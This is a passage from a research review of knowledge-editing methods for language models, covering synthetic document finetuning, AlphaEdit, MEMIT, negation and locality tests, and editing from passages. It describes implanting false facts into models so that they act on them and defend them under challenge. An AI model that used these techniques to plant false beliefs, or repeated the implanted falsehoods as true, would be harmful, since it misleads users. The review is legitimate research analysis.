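Variety in the training documents matters more than realism. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions for writing them. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to apply the fact elsewhere, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones had no clear effect.

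The researchers compared SDF with two approaches that need less compute. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT and so belongs to the same family as ROME. They did not run ROME itself.

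AlphaEdit can only link a subject to a new object, so each description had to be split into single-sentence edits. This worked poorly for long claims. If an edit gives only the vote, 52 to 48 percent, the model can't connect it with Kansas. If the sentence includes the full context, the activation that AlphaEdit uses for the subject also carries information about all the text before the subject. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore reflect both the long claims and the method, and they don't show how it would do under the same pressure with one simple triple.

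### Using the fact and defending it

The generality tests give the model tasks that depend on the fact. One false fact is that the standard oven temperature for cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response was consistent with the false fact or the true one.

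Models edited by prompting or SDF usually acted on the false fact unless it was egregious, while those edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. SDF's result is more notable because its training documents looked nothing like these tasks. The facts implanted by SDF also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean when Slocum and colleagues translated direct questions into those languages, although the training documents were all in English.

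Three tests challenged the implanted facts. In one, a system prompt told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns. Models given the false fact in a prompt often gave it up. When told that an earlier answer came from a model with false beliefs, one of them correctly replied that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, with 59 percent against. Models trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) usually kept to the false fact in all three tests and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented documents.

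These tests are closer to a real challenge than the prompts of Ma and colleagues, because nobody writes the model's concession for it. The arguments can still be weak. In the printed debate about Kansas, the challenger mainly objects that a four-point margin is too narrow to change the law so decisively. A narrow majority is still enough to pass an amendment, so a model that knew of such a vote would be right to keep its answer. The scoring may also make the edits look more robust than they are. The judge discards ambiguous responses, so a model that becomes unsure under pressure can be left out of the count instead of lowering the score.

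Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. None of the methods for lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the false facts. In one case the model mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice and still chose 450°F. But models switched between the false fact and the true one during their reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases, in either direction, so the implanted facts may have survived simply because these models seldom revise their first answer.

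### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

SDF is least reliable for egregious facts. After training on the gravity documents, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it called the law false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law.

More training helps to a degree. For plausible facts, scores on direct questions were already high after 10,000 documents, but scores for egregious facts kept rising after that. Egregious facts also need more varied documents. One such fact is an invented convention that lets programmers mark code for reviewers to skip. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, agreement with this fact fell from 80 to 50 percent.

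The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding about popular facts, since edits in both studies were weaker when they had to replace something the model had learned well.

The failures matter little for ordinary updates, such as a new chief executive or a changed election result, because these are much more like the events in the plausible groups than like a false law of gravity. Success with events after the end of the training data is less impressive, however, because the unedited model often favoured the false version already. Its training data didn't cover the true events, which tended to be surprising.

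### Telling implanted from genuine knowledge

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents an implanted fact as true or only answers as if it were, so Slocum and colleagues also looked at the model's activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the activations, to separate true from false statements about ordinary subjects such as companies and plants. They then applied it to the implanted facts. An edit passes if the probe classifies the false fact as true and the real one as false.

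Facts implanted by prompting or SDF mostly passed the probe test, except for the egregious ones. Passing is weak evidence of belief, because prompted facts passed even though prompted models often dropped the same facts under pressure. The probe may be detecting what the current context treats as true.

A stricter test used a probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and the test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

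The probe caught most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the training data end and three of the five about earlier events. It could not distinguish the most plausible implanted facts from genuine knowledge. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, so that the probe could also use traces of synthetic training, it missed two of the five facts about earlier events instead of three.

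A probe can flag an edited fact even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues broke the strict probe down into interpretable features. Some responded to false statements or hypothetical scenarios, as one might expect if the model doubted the facts. Others responded to whether something is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have been detecting the documents' style.

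### The price of deeper edits

Some methods, such as SDF, pass realistic tests, so low scores for ROME or AlphaEdit can't be explained entirely by the tests being impossible to pass, at least for plausible facts. But SDF gives up much of what made editing attractive. It needs about 20 million tokens of new text for each fact, and then a finetuning run, whereas methods like ROME start from one sentence.

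Writing the documents cost about 80 dollars per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or 16 dollars with GPT-4.1 Nano. That is cheap for one important correction, but a thousand facts would cost 16,000 to 80,000 dollars before any training. A plausible fact may need fewer documents, since agreement typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Each SDF fact is a whole story that would otherwise take many single edits. Even so, the method is better suited to a few facts that the model must apply widely than to a long list of routine updates. Most of the evidence comes from models with a single implanted fact.

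### Whether "belief" is the right word

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" for a measurable pattern of behaviour and activations. They draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who ties belief to how well attributing it explains what a system does. Their best argument that SDF models are not just pretending is a comparison with an ordinary model told to pretend that a false fact was true. The ordinary model did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning, while SDF models mostly withstood that instruction.

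Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In some versions, the notice also listed the false claims. The notices made training less effective at implanting the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the rest, even though the models could recognize the documents as false when asked. A person who read the same notice 40,000 times would have no reason to believe the story. Belief in the everyday sense responds at least somewhat to evidence about the source, but these models seem to have absorbed the plausible claims despite the notice, which makes the word "belief" harder to apply to them.

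The gravity example also makes the word "believes" hard to apply, because the model applied the law in one setting and rejected it in another. People are inconsistent too, so this doesn't settle whether the word fits, but "the model believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" would not reliably predict what the model does next. A similar statement about the Kansas vote predicts its behaviour much better.

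After SDF, a model can use a plausible new fact in unfamiliar tasks and keep to it when a user objects. All 24 facts in the study were false. This behavior is useful to a developer if the new fact is true, but the same persistence would make a mistaken edit hard for users to correct.

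## Questions to which the new answer is wrong

Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The usual tests of success ask for her mother tongue in several wordings, and the right answer is always "English". A model that has learned the new fact passes, but so does one that has only learned to write "English" whenever Darrieux's name comes up. Locality questions are about other people, such as Montesquieu, so they can't distinguish the two models. To distinguish them, a test would have to mention Darrieux and make "English" the wrong answer.

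### Plain and negated edits

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, built such a test by adding the word "not". They used it in the edit, in the test prompt, in both, or in neither. For Darrieux, every edit and test prompt begins "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux", and the table shows how each one continues:

| Edit continues | Test prompt continues | What the model should write |
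|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | English |
| "is English" | "is not" | Anything but English |
| "is not English" | "is not" | English |
| "is not English" | "is" | Anything but English |

In their illustration, the edited model writes "English" all four times.

They tested MEMIT and eight related editors, all of which change what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject's name. For each dataset they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and counted an output only if every token matched the target. The table gives the percentage of matching outputs for three of the editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MEMIT-LTI is a variant from a paper on overfitting in edited models, and WikiCounterfact is another set of invented facts. High scores are good in the first two columns of numbers and bad in the last two.

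| Dataset | Method | Both plain | Both negated | Plain edit, negated test | Negated edit, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 98.2 | 97.8 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 96.0 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| | MEMIT-LTI | 97.7 | 97.0 | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| zsRE | MEMIT | 95.5 | 94.8 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 93.6 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| | MEMIT-LTI | 93.6 | 93.6 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
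| MQuAKE | MEMIT | 96.7 | 95.6 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 91.4 | 89.8 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| | MEMIT-LTI | 94.6 | 92.8 | 56.9 | 76.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | MEMIT | 77.5 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 43.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 65.4 | 64.2 | 4.2 | 36.2 |
| | MEMIT-LTI | 69.8 | 66.9 | 5.4 | 34.2 |

Liu and colleagues subtract the mismatched scores from the matched ones and call the average difference "rectified efficacy". For MEMIT it is 22.6 points on CounterFact and only 9.9 on zsRE. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the other model they tested, gives similar results.

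The paper concludes that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but its table doesn't support this for WikiCounterfact. After a plain edit on that dataset, Llama-3 completes the negated prompt with the target in only 4 to 8 percent of cases, whichever method made the edit. The paper describes the mismatched scores on this dataset as usually higher than elsewhere, but the table shows the reverse. Adding "not" to the edit has less effect, since the model still completes the plain prompt with the target in 34 to 56 percent of cases.

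The WikiCounterfact result looks much worse under the older criterion, which only compares the probabilities of the target and the original answer. With MEMIT, the target is still more probable than the original answer on 80.3 percent of the negated prompts. The word "not" usually stops the model from writing the target, but it seldom makes the original answer more probable than the target.

### The shortcut explanation

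Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone adds faint noise to a picture of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The noise has nothing to do with gibbons and works only because the network contains shortcuts. Editing likewise involves finding a small change that produces a chosen output. The editor's objective rewards the model for writing "English" after Darrieux's name and includes no case in which the model should write something else after it. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that the edit ties "Darrieux" to "English" and that the words in between have little effect. Gu and colleagues reach a similar view from different tests, and describe editors that score well by imitating the target without replacing what the model had stored.

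Part of this follows almost inevitably from how these editors work. A language model reads from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The plain and negated edits therefore write to the same key and can differ only in the value they store. In both cases the optimization searches for a value that makes "English" probable a word or two later, and the simplest such value probably links Darrieux strongly to English.

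But ordinary facts may work in much the same way. The tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues suggest that an unedited model also retrieves "French" at the end of Darrieux's name, so later layers have to handle "not". If they handle it badly, an unedited model will fail on negated prompts too, and the failures of edited models will be weak evidence about editing.

Unedited models handle negation badly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, wrote 648 pairs of prompts, each made up of a negated prompt, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and its counterpart without the negation. They checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher score than the answer to the other prompt. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 95.2 percent of plain prompts and 50.5 percent of negated ones, about what guessing would give. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 93.5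 and 57.6 percent.

Adding "not" moved the balance between the two answers in the right direction in 97.4 percent of Llama-3.1's pairs, but often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that usually go with the denied concept. When they stopped those layers from drawing on earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8 percent, though they chose the starting layer that worked best on those same prompts. They found that this bias arises in pre-training, so a shortcut of this kind exists before anyone edits the model.

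Even so, editing probably makes matters worse. Llama-3.1 preferred the wrong answer on 49.5 percent of Zhou's negated prompts, so it ranked that answer first on at most 49.5 percent of them. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3 wrote the target on 69.4 percent of negated CounterFact prompts and 87.0 percent of negated zsRE prompts. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. A strong edit could also produce the gap without any special shortcut. If the edit makes the target far more probable than an ordinary fact would be, the usual drop in probability from "not" will less often be enough to change the model's answer.

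Liu and colleagues give no scores for unedited models, so their results don't show how much of the failure comes from editing. An easy way to check this directly would be to add "not" to prompts about facts the unedited model knows and count how often it still writes the known answer. They also tested only one family of methods. To support their claim that the problem is intrinsic to precise editing, they would need to test an editor trained on negated prompts as well as plain ones.

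### When no single answer is right

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatched combinations have no fixed correct answer. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" can end in "French", "Russian" or many other words. They count only the target, "English", as an error, which is lenient, but even that error is hard to interpret. People usually deny something that a reader might otherwise suppose, so a language is likely to follow "not", and the edit has made English the most prominent one. Ending the sentence with "English" also makes it true of the real Darrieux. A model that wrote "not English but French" would be stating the old fact, yet they would count this as the same error as blindly repeating the target.

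An edit can also deny an invented fact, such as the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The denial is true, so the model should still answer "French". After MEMIT makes these edits, however, Llama-3 gives the denied answer to 81.5 percent of plain CounterFact prompts. Someone who used an editor like this to deny a rumour might therefore teach the model to repeat it.

Editing in negated facts doesn't seem to teach a model negation either. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) asked models whether statements contained false or unsupported claims, then asked again after inserting "not" and reversing the correct verdict. On question-answering items, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5 to 55.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. When they used AlphaEdit to add 1,000 negated facts, the model's judgments of negated text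 improved slightly, but its judgments of the original statements got worse on one of the test sets. They left out ROME and MEMIT because both damaged performance on the original statements too much.

### Asking whether the new fact is true

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the edited model the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and asked whether it was true or false. The correct response no longer contains the target, "English", so the model can't pass just by habitually writing that word.

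On CounterFact with Llama-3, AlphaEdit scored 76.5 percent and MEMIT 64.6 percent, compared with 95.6 and 98.2 percent when the model had to produce the target itself. With Qwen2.5, the two editors scored only 31.2 and 37.3 percent. With Llama-3, both editors scored lower on MQuAKE than on CounterFact, at about a third.

These scores count against the strongest form of the shortcut explanation, at least for Llama-3. Liu and colleagues left out statements for which the model answered "true" both before and after the edit, so the successes must be cases where its answer changed to "true". A bare link between two words would not obviously cause that change. The same rule may also make the edits look worse than they are. If the model answered "true" before the edit, the statement is left out when the answer stays the same but apparently counts as a failure when it changes to "false", so these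 statements can only lower the score.

The test also has the fault it was meant to expose. Its right answer is always "true", so an editor that made the model call everything true would get a perfect score. EMMET may have done this to Qwen2.5. It produced only 38.2 percent of the MQuAKE targets but scored 74.1 percent on the verdicts, where no other method exceeded 17 percent. The test would have caught this if it had also included statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", which the edited model should now call false.

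### CounterFact+ and unrelated questions

An edit that ties a name to a target too strongly may affect answers about other subjects if the name appears nearby. In an early demonstration, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used the editing method ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts".

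Their benchmark, CounterFact+, takes CounterFact's locality prompts and puts the edited statement in front of each one. For the Darrieux edit, a prompt reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". These are the pass rates after single edits, in percent:

| Model | Method | Locality prompt alone | After the edited statement |
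|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 78 | 52 |
| | FT-L | 71 | 38 |
| | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| | FT-L | 79 | 54 |
| | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited GPT-J loses 20 points too, because the prompt now contains the word "English", so the fair comparison is between edited and unedited models on the same prompt. On the bare prompts, ROME's score on GPT-J is 4 points below the unedited model's, but after the edited statement it is 30 points below. For MEMIT the gap grows from 1 point to 23, and for FT-L only from 4 to 9. These gaps are better evidence of an overactive link than the negation scores, which lack a baseline from the unedited model. The evidence would be stronger if some prompts had mentioned Darrieux without "English", since an edited model may also be more prone to copy the target from the prompt.

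FT-L has the lowest or joint lowest score on bare prompts but the best score when the edited statement is added. That doesn't make it the best editor, because it does worse on reworded prompts, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues point out, and an edit that barely works will naturally change little else.

They also compared the edited and unedited models' whole distributions over the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

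$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)},$$

where $P$ is the distribution before the edit and $P^*$ the one after it. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. Putting the edited statement first multiplied this divergence on GPT-J by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for FT-L. The printed values are too small to fit the changes in probability that the same paper reports, so they are probably averages over the vocabulary instead of sums, but that wouldn't affect the ratios.

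The largest model in this study has 6 billion parameters, and all the models are now old. Larger models seemed less affected, though part of their advantage was already present before editing.

### What the usual locality scores miss

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, which shares several authors with the negation study, argues that locality scores are unreliable even on bare prompts. The scores compare an edited model's answers with the dataset's, although locality depends on whether the edit changed the model's answers. The researchers gave unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from zsRE, and GPT-5-nano judged that only 33 percent of its answers agreed with the dataset's. On CounterFact, 51 percent did.

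The scoring adds more errors. Even on zsRE questions that Llama-3 could answer, it produced the exact string only 0.5 percent of the time, because it tends to phrase the answer differently. Teacher forcing, by contrast, gives credit even on questions the model can't answer. The unedited model matched 37.6 percent of tokens on those questions and 40.6 percent on questions it could answer, so the score hardly depends on whether it can answer the question.

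To see whether the scores respond to damage, the researchers varied the setting in MEMIT that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. They changed it by a factor of 10,000 and made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch at each value. The usual locality score, which compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 percent.

They propose to ignore the dataset's answers and compare the model with its former self. One measure is the divergence that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had used. The other takes the $k$ most probable first tokens of the response before the edit, $S_k(q,\theta)$, and after it, $S_k(q,\theta^*)$, and reports the share that appear in both:

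$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$, this is the share of questions for which the most probable first token stays the same. In the MEMIT experiment it ranged from 74.1 percent with the weakest protection to 95.4 percent with the strongest.

The new measure nearly reverses the ranking of methods on zsRE. These are results for Llama-3 after 2,000 edits, in percent:

| Method | Efficacy | Locality, teacher forcing | Locality, exact answer | Same first token |
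|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.1 | 38.6 | 0.2 | 100 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 47.8 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 6.8 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 5.1 | 46.0 |
| WISE | 40.6 | 39.3 | 0.1 | 53.1 |
| RLEdit | 71.0 | 36.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

AdaEdit and PMET have the best teacher-forced locality of the ten methods in the full comparison. Their scores are well above the unedited model's, yet they change the first token for more than 85 percent of the questions. WISE scores highest on the new measure, but its efficacy is barely above the unedited model's, so it preserves more in part because it edits very little.

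An edit to one fact should not make a model better at answering unrelated questions. The most likely explanation is that the zsRE targets are short names, and 2,000 such edits teach the model to begin its answers with a name instead of a full sentence. That would explain why exact matches rise from 0.2 to 10.0 percent with AdaEdit, and it would also change the first token. If so, the new measure partly reflects how the model phrases an answer, and a low score doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact.

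The paper's other arguments for its measures are weaker than they look. The protection setting limits how far the edit can shift the model's internal states on other text, so a score that measures change in the output is almost bound to follow it. The researchers also report that methods rank much more consistently across CounterFact and zsRE under the new measures, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.10 under the old ones. But one of the two correlations averaged to get 0.10 is between different scores, because the probability comparison on CounterFact has no counterpart on zsRE. Exact match, which they used on both datasets, has a correlation of 0.28.

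Comparing the edited model with the original is still better, because it doesn't count facts that the model never knew as damage from the edit. This comparison would measure lost knowledge more accurately if it used complete answers and a judge decided whether they state the same fact. It could also use prompts like those in CounterFact+, since the new study uses bare questions and would miss an edit that changes other answers only when the edit's subject is mentioned.

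## Facts taught from passages and edits tested in long answers

Most of the edits described so far start from one sentence with the subject and the new answer marked, and most of the tests check answers of a few words. In practice, a developer is more likely to learn of a change from a news story or a report, and a user may want a whole article about the subject.

### One fact as a triplet and as a passage

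Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, taught models the same facts in three forms. One of their edits changes the United Kingdom's head of government from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The first form is the usual triplet. The second is a passage, here a Wikipedia summary that opens by calling Sunak a British politician and Prime Minister. The third is every triplet ChatGPT could extract from the passage, including one for Sunak's date of birth.

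The benchmark has 975 edits from CounterFact, 436 from MQuAKE and 1,067 real changes, which Wu and colleagues found in Wikidata and named WikiUpdate. ChatGPT wrote the passages for the invented facts. These are the success rates for GPT-J, in percent, with one edit at a time:

| Method | CounterFact: triplet | CounterFact: passage | CounterFact: extracted triplets | WikiUpdate: triplet | WikiUpdate: passage | WikiUpdate: extracted triplets |
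|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 98.7 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| IKE (in-context editing) | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

ROME and MEMIT have no passage scores because they need a marked subject and object. IKE does best on passages because it leaves the passage in the prompt, so the model only has to read it.

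Part of the gap probably comes from the wording of the test. A triplet edit normally trains the model on the same prompt used in the test, while a passage states the fact in other words. Testing reworded prompts would have made the comparison fairer, but Wu and colleagues did not do this. Some passages also give the answer before the subject. In one record, the test prompt is "The original language of Stacked was" and the target is Tamil, but both sentences in the passage that link the two mention Tamil first. A model trained to predict the next word in this passage gets little practice at producing "Tamil" after "Stacked". The Sunak passage also starts from the answer to the test question.

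Extracting triplets first doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues examined 100 CounterFact edits that failed when MEMIT worked from triplets extracted by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had missed or garbled the key fact in only 22 of them. In the other 78, the edited model still gave the old answer or an irrelevant one. For example, the triplets about the mathematician Eli Maor correctly included the target birthplace, Portsmouth, but the model still answered "Israel".

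All six of Maor's triplets have the same subject, so MEMIT has to store different values under nearly the same key, and the result is a compromise between them. This probably explains many of the failures. A passage yields about six triplets on average in CounterFact and 14 in WikiUpdate, where the scores are even lower.

### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the whole passage the target answer. Their benchmark, UnKEBench, has 1,000 invented passages, each with a question that ChatGPT wrote for it. One passage describes George Rankin's career as a city council member and state representative. The edit prompt is "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and the model should respond with the full passage. Shorter sub-questions test details, such as how long Rankin has been in politics ("Over a decade").

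The editing method UnKE searches for an internal state that makes the passage probable, as MEMIT does for a short answer. It uses the state at the last token of the question, so nobody has to mark a subject. It then trains one whole layer, including its attention, to produce that state while keeping the states for earlier tokens and for samples of other text unchanged.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat. The first two columns of numbers are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the passage's word sequence the output reproduces. The last column is a factual accuracy score for the sub-questions. All scores run from 0 to 100.

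| Method | Passage, from the edit prompt | Passage, from a reworded prompt | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.1 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 85.1 | 85.3 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 98.7 | 77.7 | 42.5 |
| Passage placed in the prompt | 39.4 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

A model edited with UnKE recites the passage almost perfectly but gets fewer than half of the details right when asked for them separately. When the passage is given in the prompt instead, the model scores low on recitation but does better on the details. The low recitation score is not a fault in this case, because a sensible answer to a question about Rankin's occupation is only a few words long.

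Deng and colleagues compare putting the passage in the prompt to cheating, because it leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged. It is still a useful control, because the score of 94.6 shows that the passages contain the answers to the sub-questions. Unanswerable questions therefore can't explain UnKE's score of 42.5. But Deng and colleagues give no sub-question score for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 42.5 comes from the edit.

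### Facts that depend on the text before them

Fine-tuning a model on a passage is a more natural way to teach it facts, since the model originally learned its facts by predicting the next token in ordinary text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found that a model trained this way learns each fact together with the text that came before it, and recalls the fact less well when that text is missing.

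Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on AKEW's CounterFact passages, using ordinary fine-tuning of one feed-forward module, LoRA, and its variant AdaLoRA. Each passage comes with several test prompts, ordered by where their answers appear in the passage. For a passage about Marek Edelman, the model must first complete "Marek Edelman was a" with a description of him as a Polish-Jewish activist. Later prompts cover where he worked and his part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising. They also rewrote these prompts as ordinary questions.

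Scores fell steadily the later a fact appeared in the passage. ROUGE-L was up to 56.0 percent lower for facts after the sixth position than for facts in the first, and a measure of semantic similarity was up to 38.3 percent lower. The decline appeared with all three training methods, both models and both kinds of prompt, and again on UnKEBench.

Zhou and colleagues tested their explanation against the possibility that later facts are vaguer or harder to ask about. They put the original preceding text back in front of each prompt, after checking that it did not contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer, which had been much lower for late facts, rose almost to the level for early ones. The question and answer were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the missing text caused much of the loss.

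The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to an unedited model given the same text, because a paragraph about Edelman's life makes some answers easier to guess even for a model that never trained on it. The tests also did not include different text about the same person, so it isn't clear whether the model needs the original words or only the topic.

The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct still retains some of these facts without the preceding text. It scores 51.8 on sentence completions, compared with 17.6 for the unedited model, but its lead on ordinary questions is much smaller, at 42.8 to 36.7. Completions look more like the sentences in the passage, so the edit seems to depend on the passage's wording as well as on the preceding text.

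Yang and colleagues object to bare questions because they leave out the complexity of real queries. In most of the studies so far the bare prompt is the easy case, but for facts taught from passages it is harder than a prompt that includes the first half of the document. It is also close to ordinary use, since a user is unlikely to supply half of a document that only the developer has seen. A test inflates the score when it closely resembles the training text, whether it repeats the bare prompt used to make the edit or the opening of the document that taught the fact.

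### Why training ties a fact to its surroundings

Zhou and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified transformer that takes one training step. Only two earlier words get much attention when the model predicts the target: a relevant word, such as the subject's name, and a context word that happens to be nearby. Let $\delta$ be the attention on the context word divided by that on the relevant word, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The relevant word already has an old association that competes with the target. For a suitable strength of that association, the scores after the step are approximately:

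| Words present in the prompt | Score of the target | Score of the old association |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant word and context word | $\eta$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+\delta^2}$ |
| Relevant word only | $\dfrac{\eta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$ |

The model gives the higher-scoring answer. Suppose both words get equal attention, so $\delta = 1$, and $\eta = 0.8$. With both words present, the target scores 0.8 and the old answer scores 0.5. Without the context word, the target scores 0.57 and the old answer 0.71, so the model gives the old answer. This happens because the training step divided the new association between the two words, and the relevant word's share is too small to outweigh its existing association.

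This happens for any $\eta$ between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1. With a larger learning rate, the model would predict the target in both cases, so the theorem shows only that training can produce context reliance. Zhou and colleagues call the effect inherent to gradient-based training, which is a stronger claim than their proof supports. They acknowledge that real training takes many steps, and they found that going from 10 to 30 steps did not remove the decline. One likely reason is that once the model predicts a word well given the full passage, the training loss is small, so further training does little to teach it to predict the word without the passage. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the decline was steeper in the larger ones.

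Two simple remedies failed. Training on several paraphrases of each passage lowered scores at every position. Training on each sentence separately raised scores slightly for late facts but lowered them much more for early ones, perhaps because a sentence that begins with "he" is unclear without the rest of the passage.

The scores still declined with position after this splitting, even though no sentence then had earlier text to depend on. Context reliance therefore can't fully explain the decline. Late facts must also be harder for other reasons, and unclear pronouns are a plausible one.

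### COIN, a remedy that shortens the context

COIN (Context-Independent editing) trains the model to make the same prediction from a few recent tokens as it makes from the whole preceding text. For a passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it adds this term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\Big).$$

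The window $k$ is 5 tokens for chat models and 10 for the others. Another term discourages weight changes that would affect how the model processes ordinary Wikipedia text. ROUGE-L declined by 22.9 percent with COIN, compared with 41.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

These are average scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without the preceding text. Each is the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L precision and recall, so both surplus and missing words lower an answer's score.

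| Method | AKEW, completions | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit, on triplets | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

The 23.6 percent improvement in editing success claimed in the paper's abstract is the relative gain on UnKEBench, from 36.0 to 44.5. That score measures word overlap, not the share of edits that succeed. COIN is still ahead in every column, and removing the alignment term eliminates most of its lead over fine-tuning on completions.

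AlphaEdit did worse than fine-tuning even though Zhou and colleagues made its task easier by turning the test questions into triplets. UnKE hardly differed from the unedited model. It learned to produce each passage in response to one particular question, which seems to barely help with other questions about the same passage.

One UnKEBench passage gives Kalevi Kull's birth as May 16, 1952, in Florentia, and then discusses his birth certificate. When asked when Kull was born, the fine-tuned model began "According to his birth certificate" and continued with the passage without giving the date. COIN answered "On 16 May 1952."

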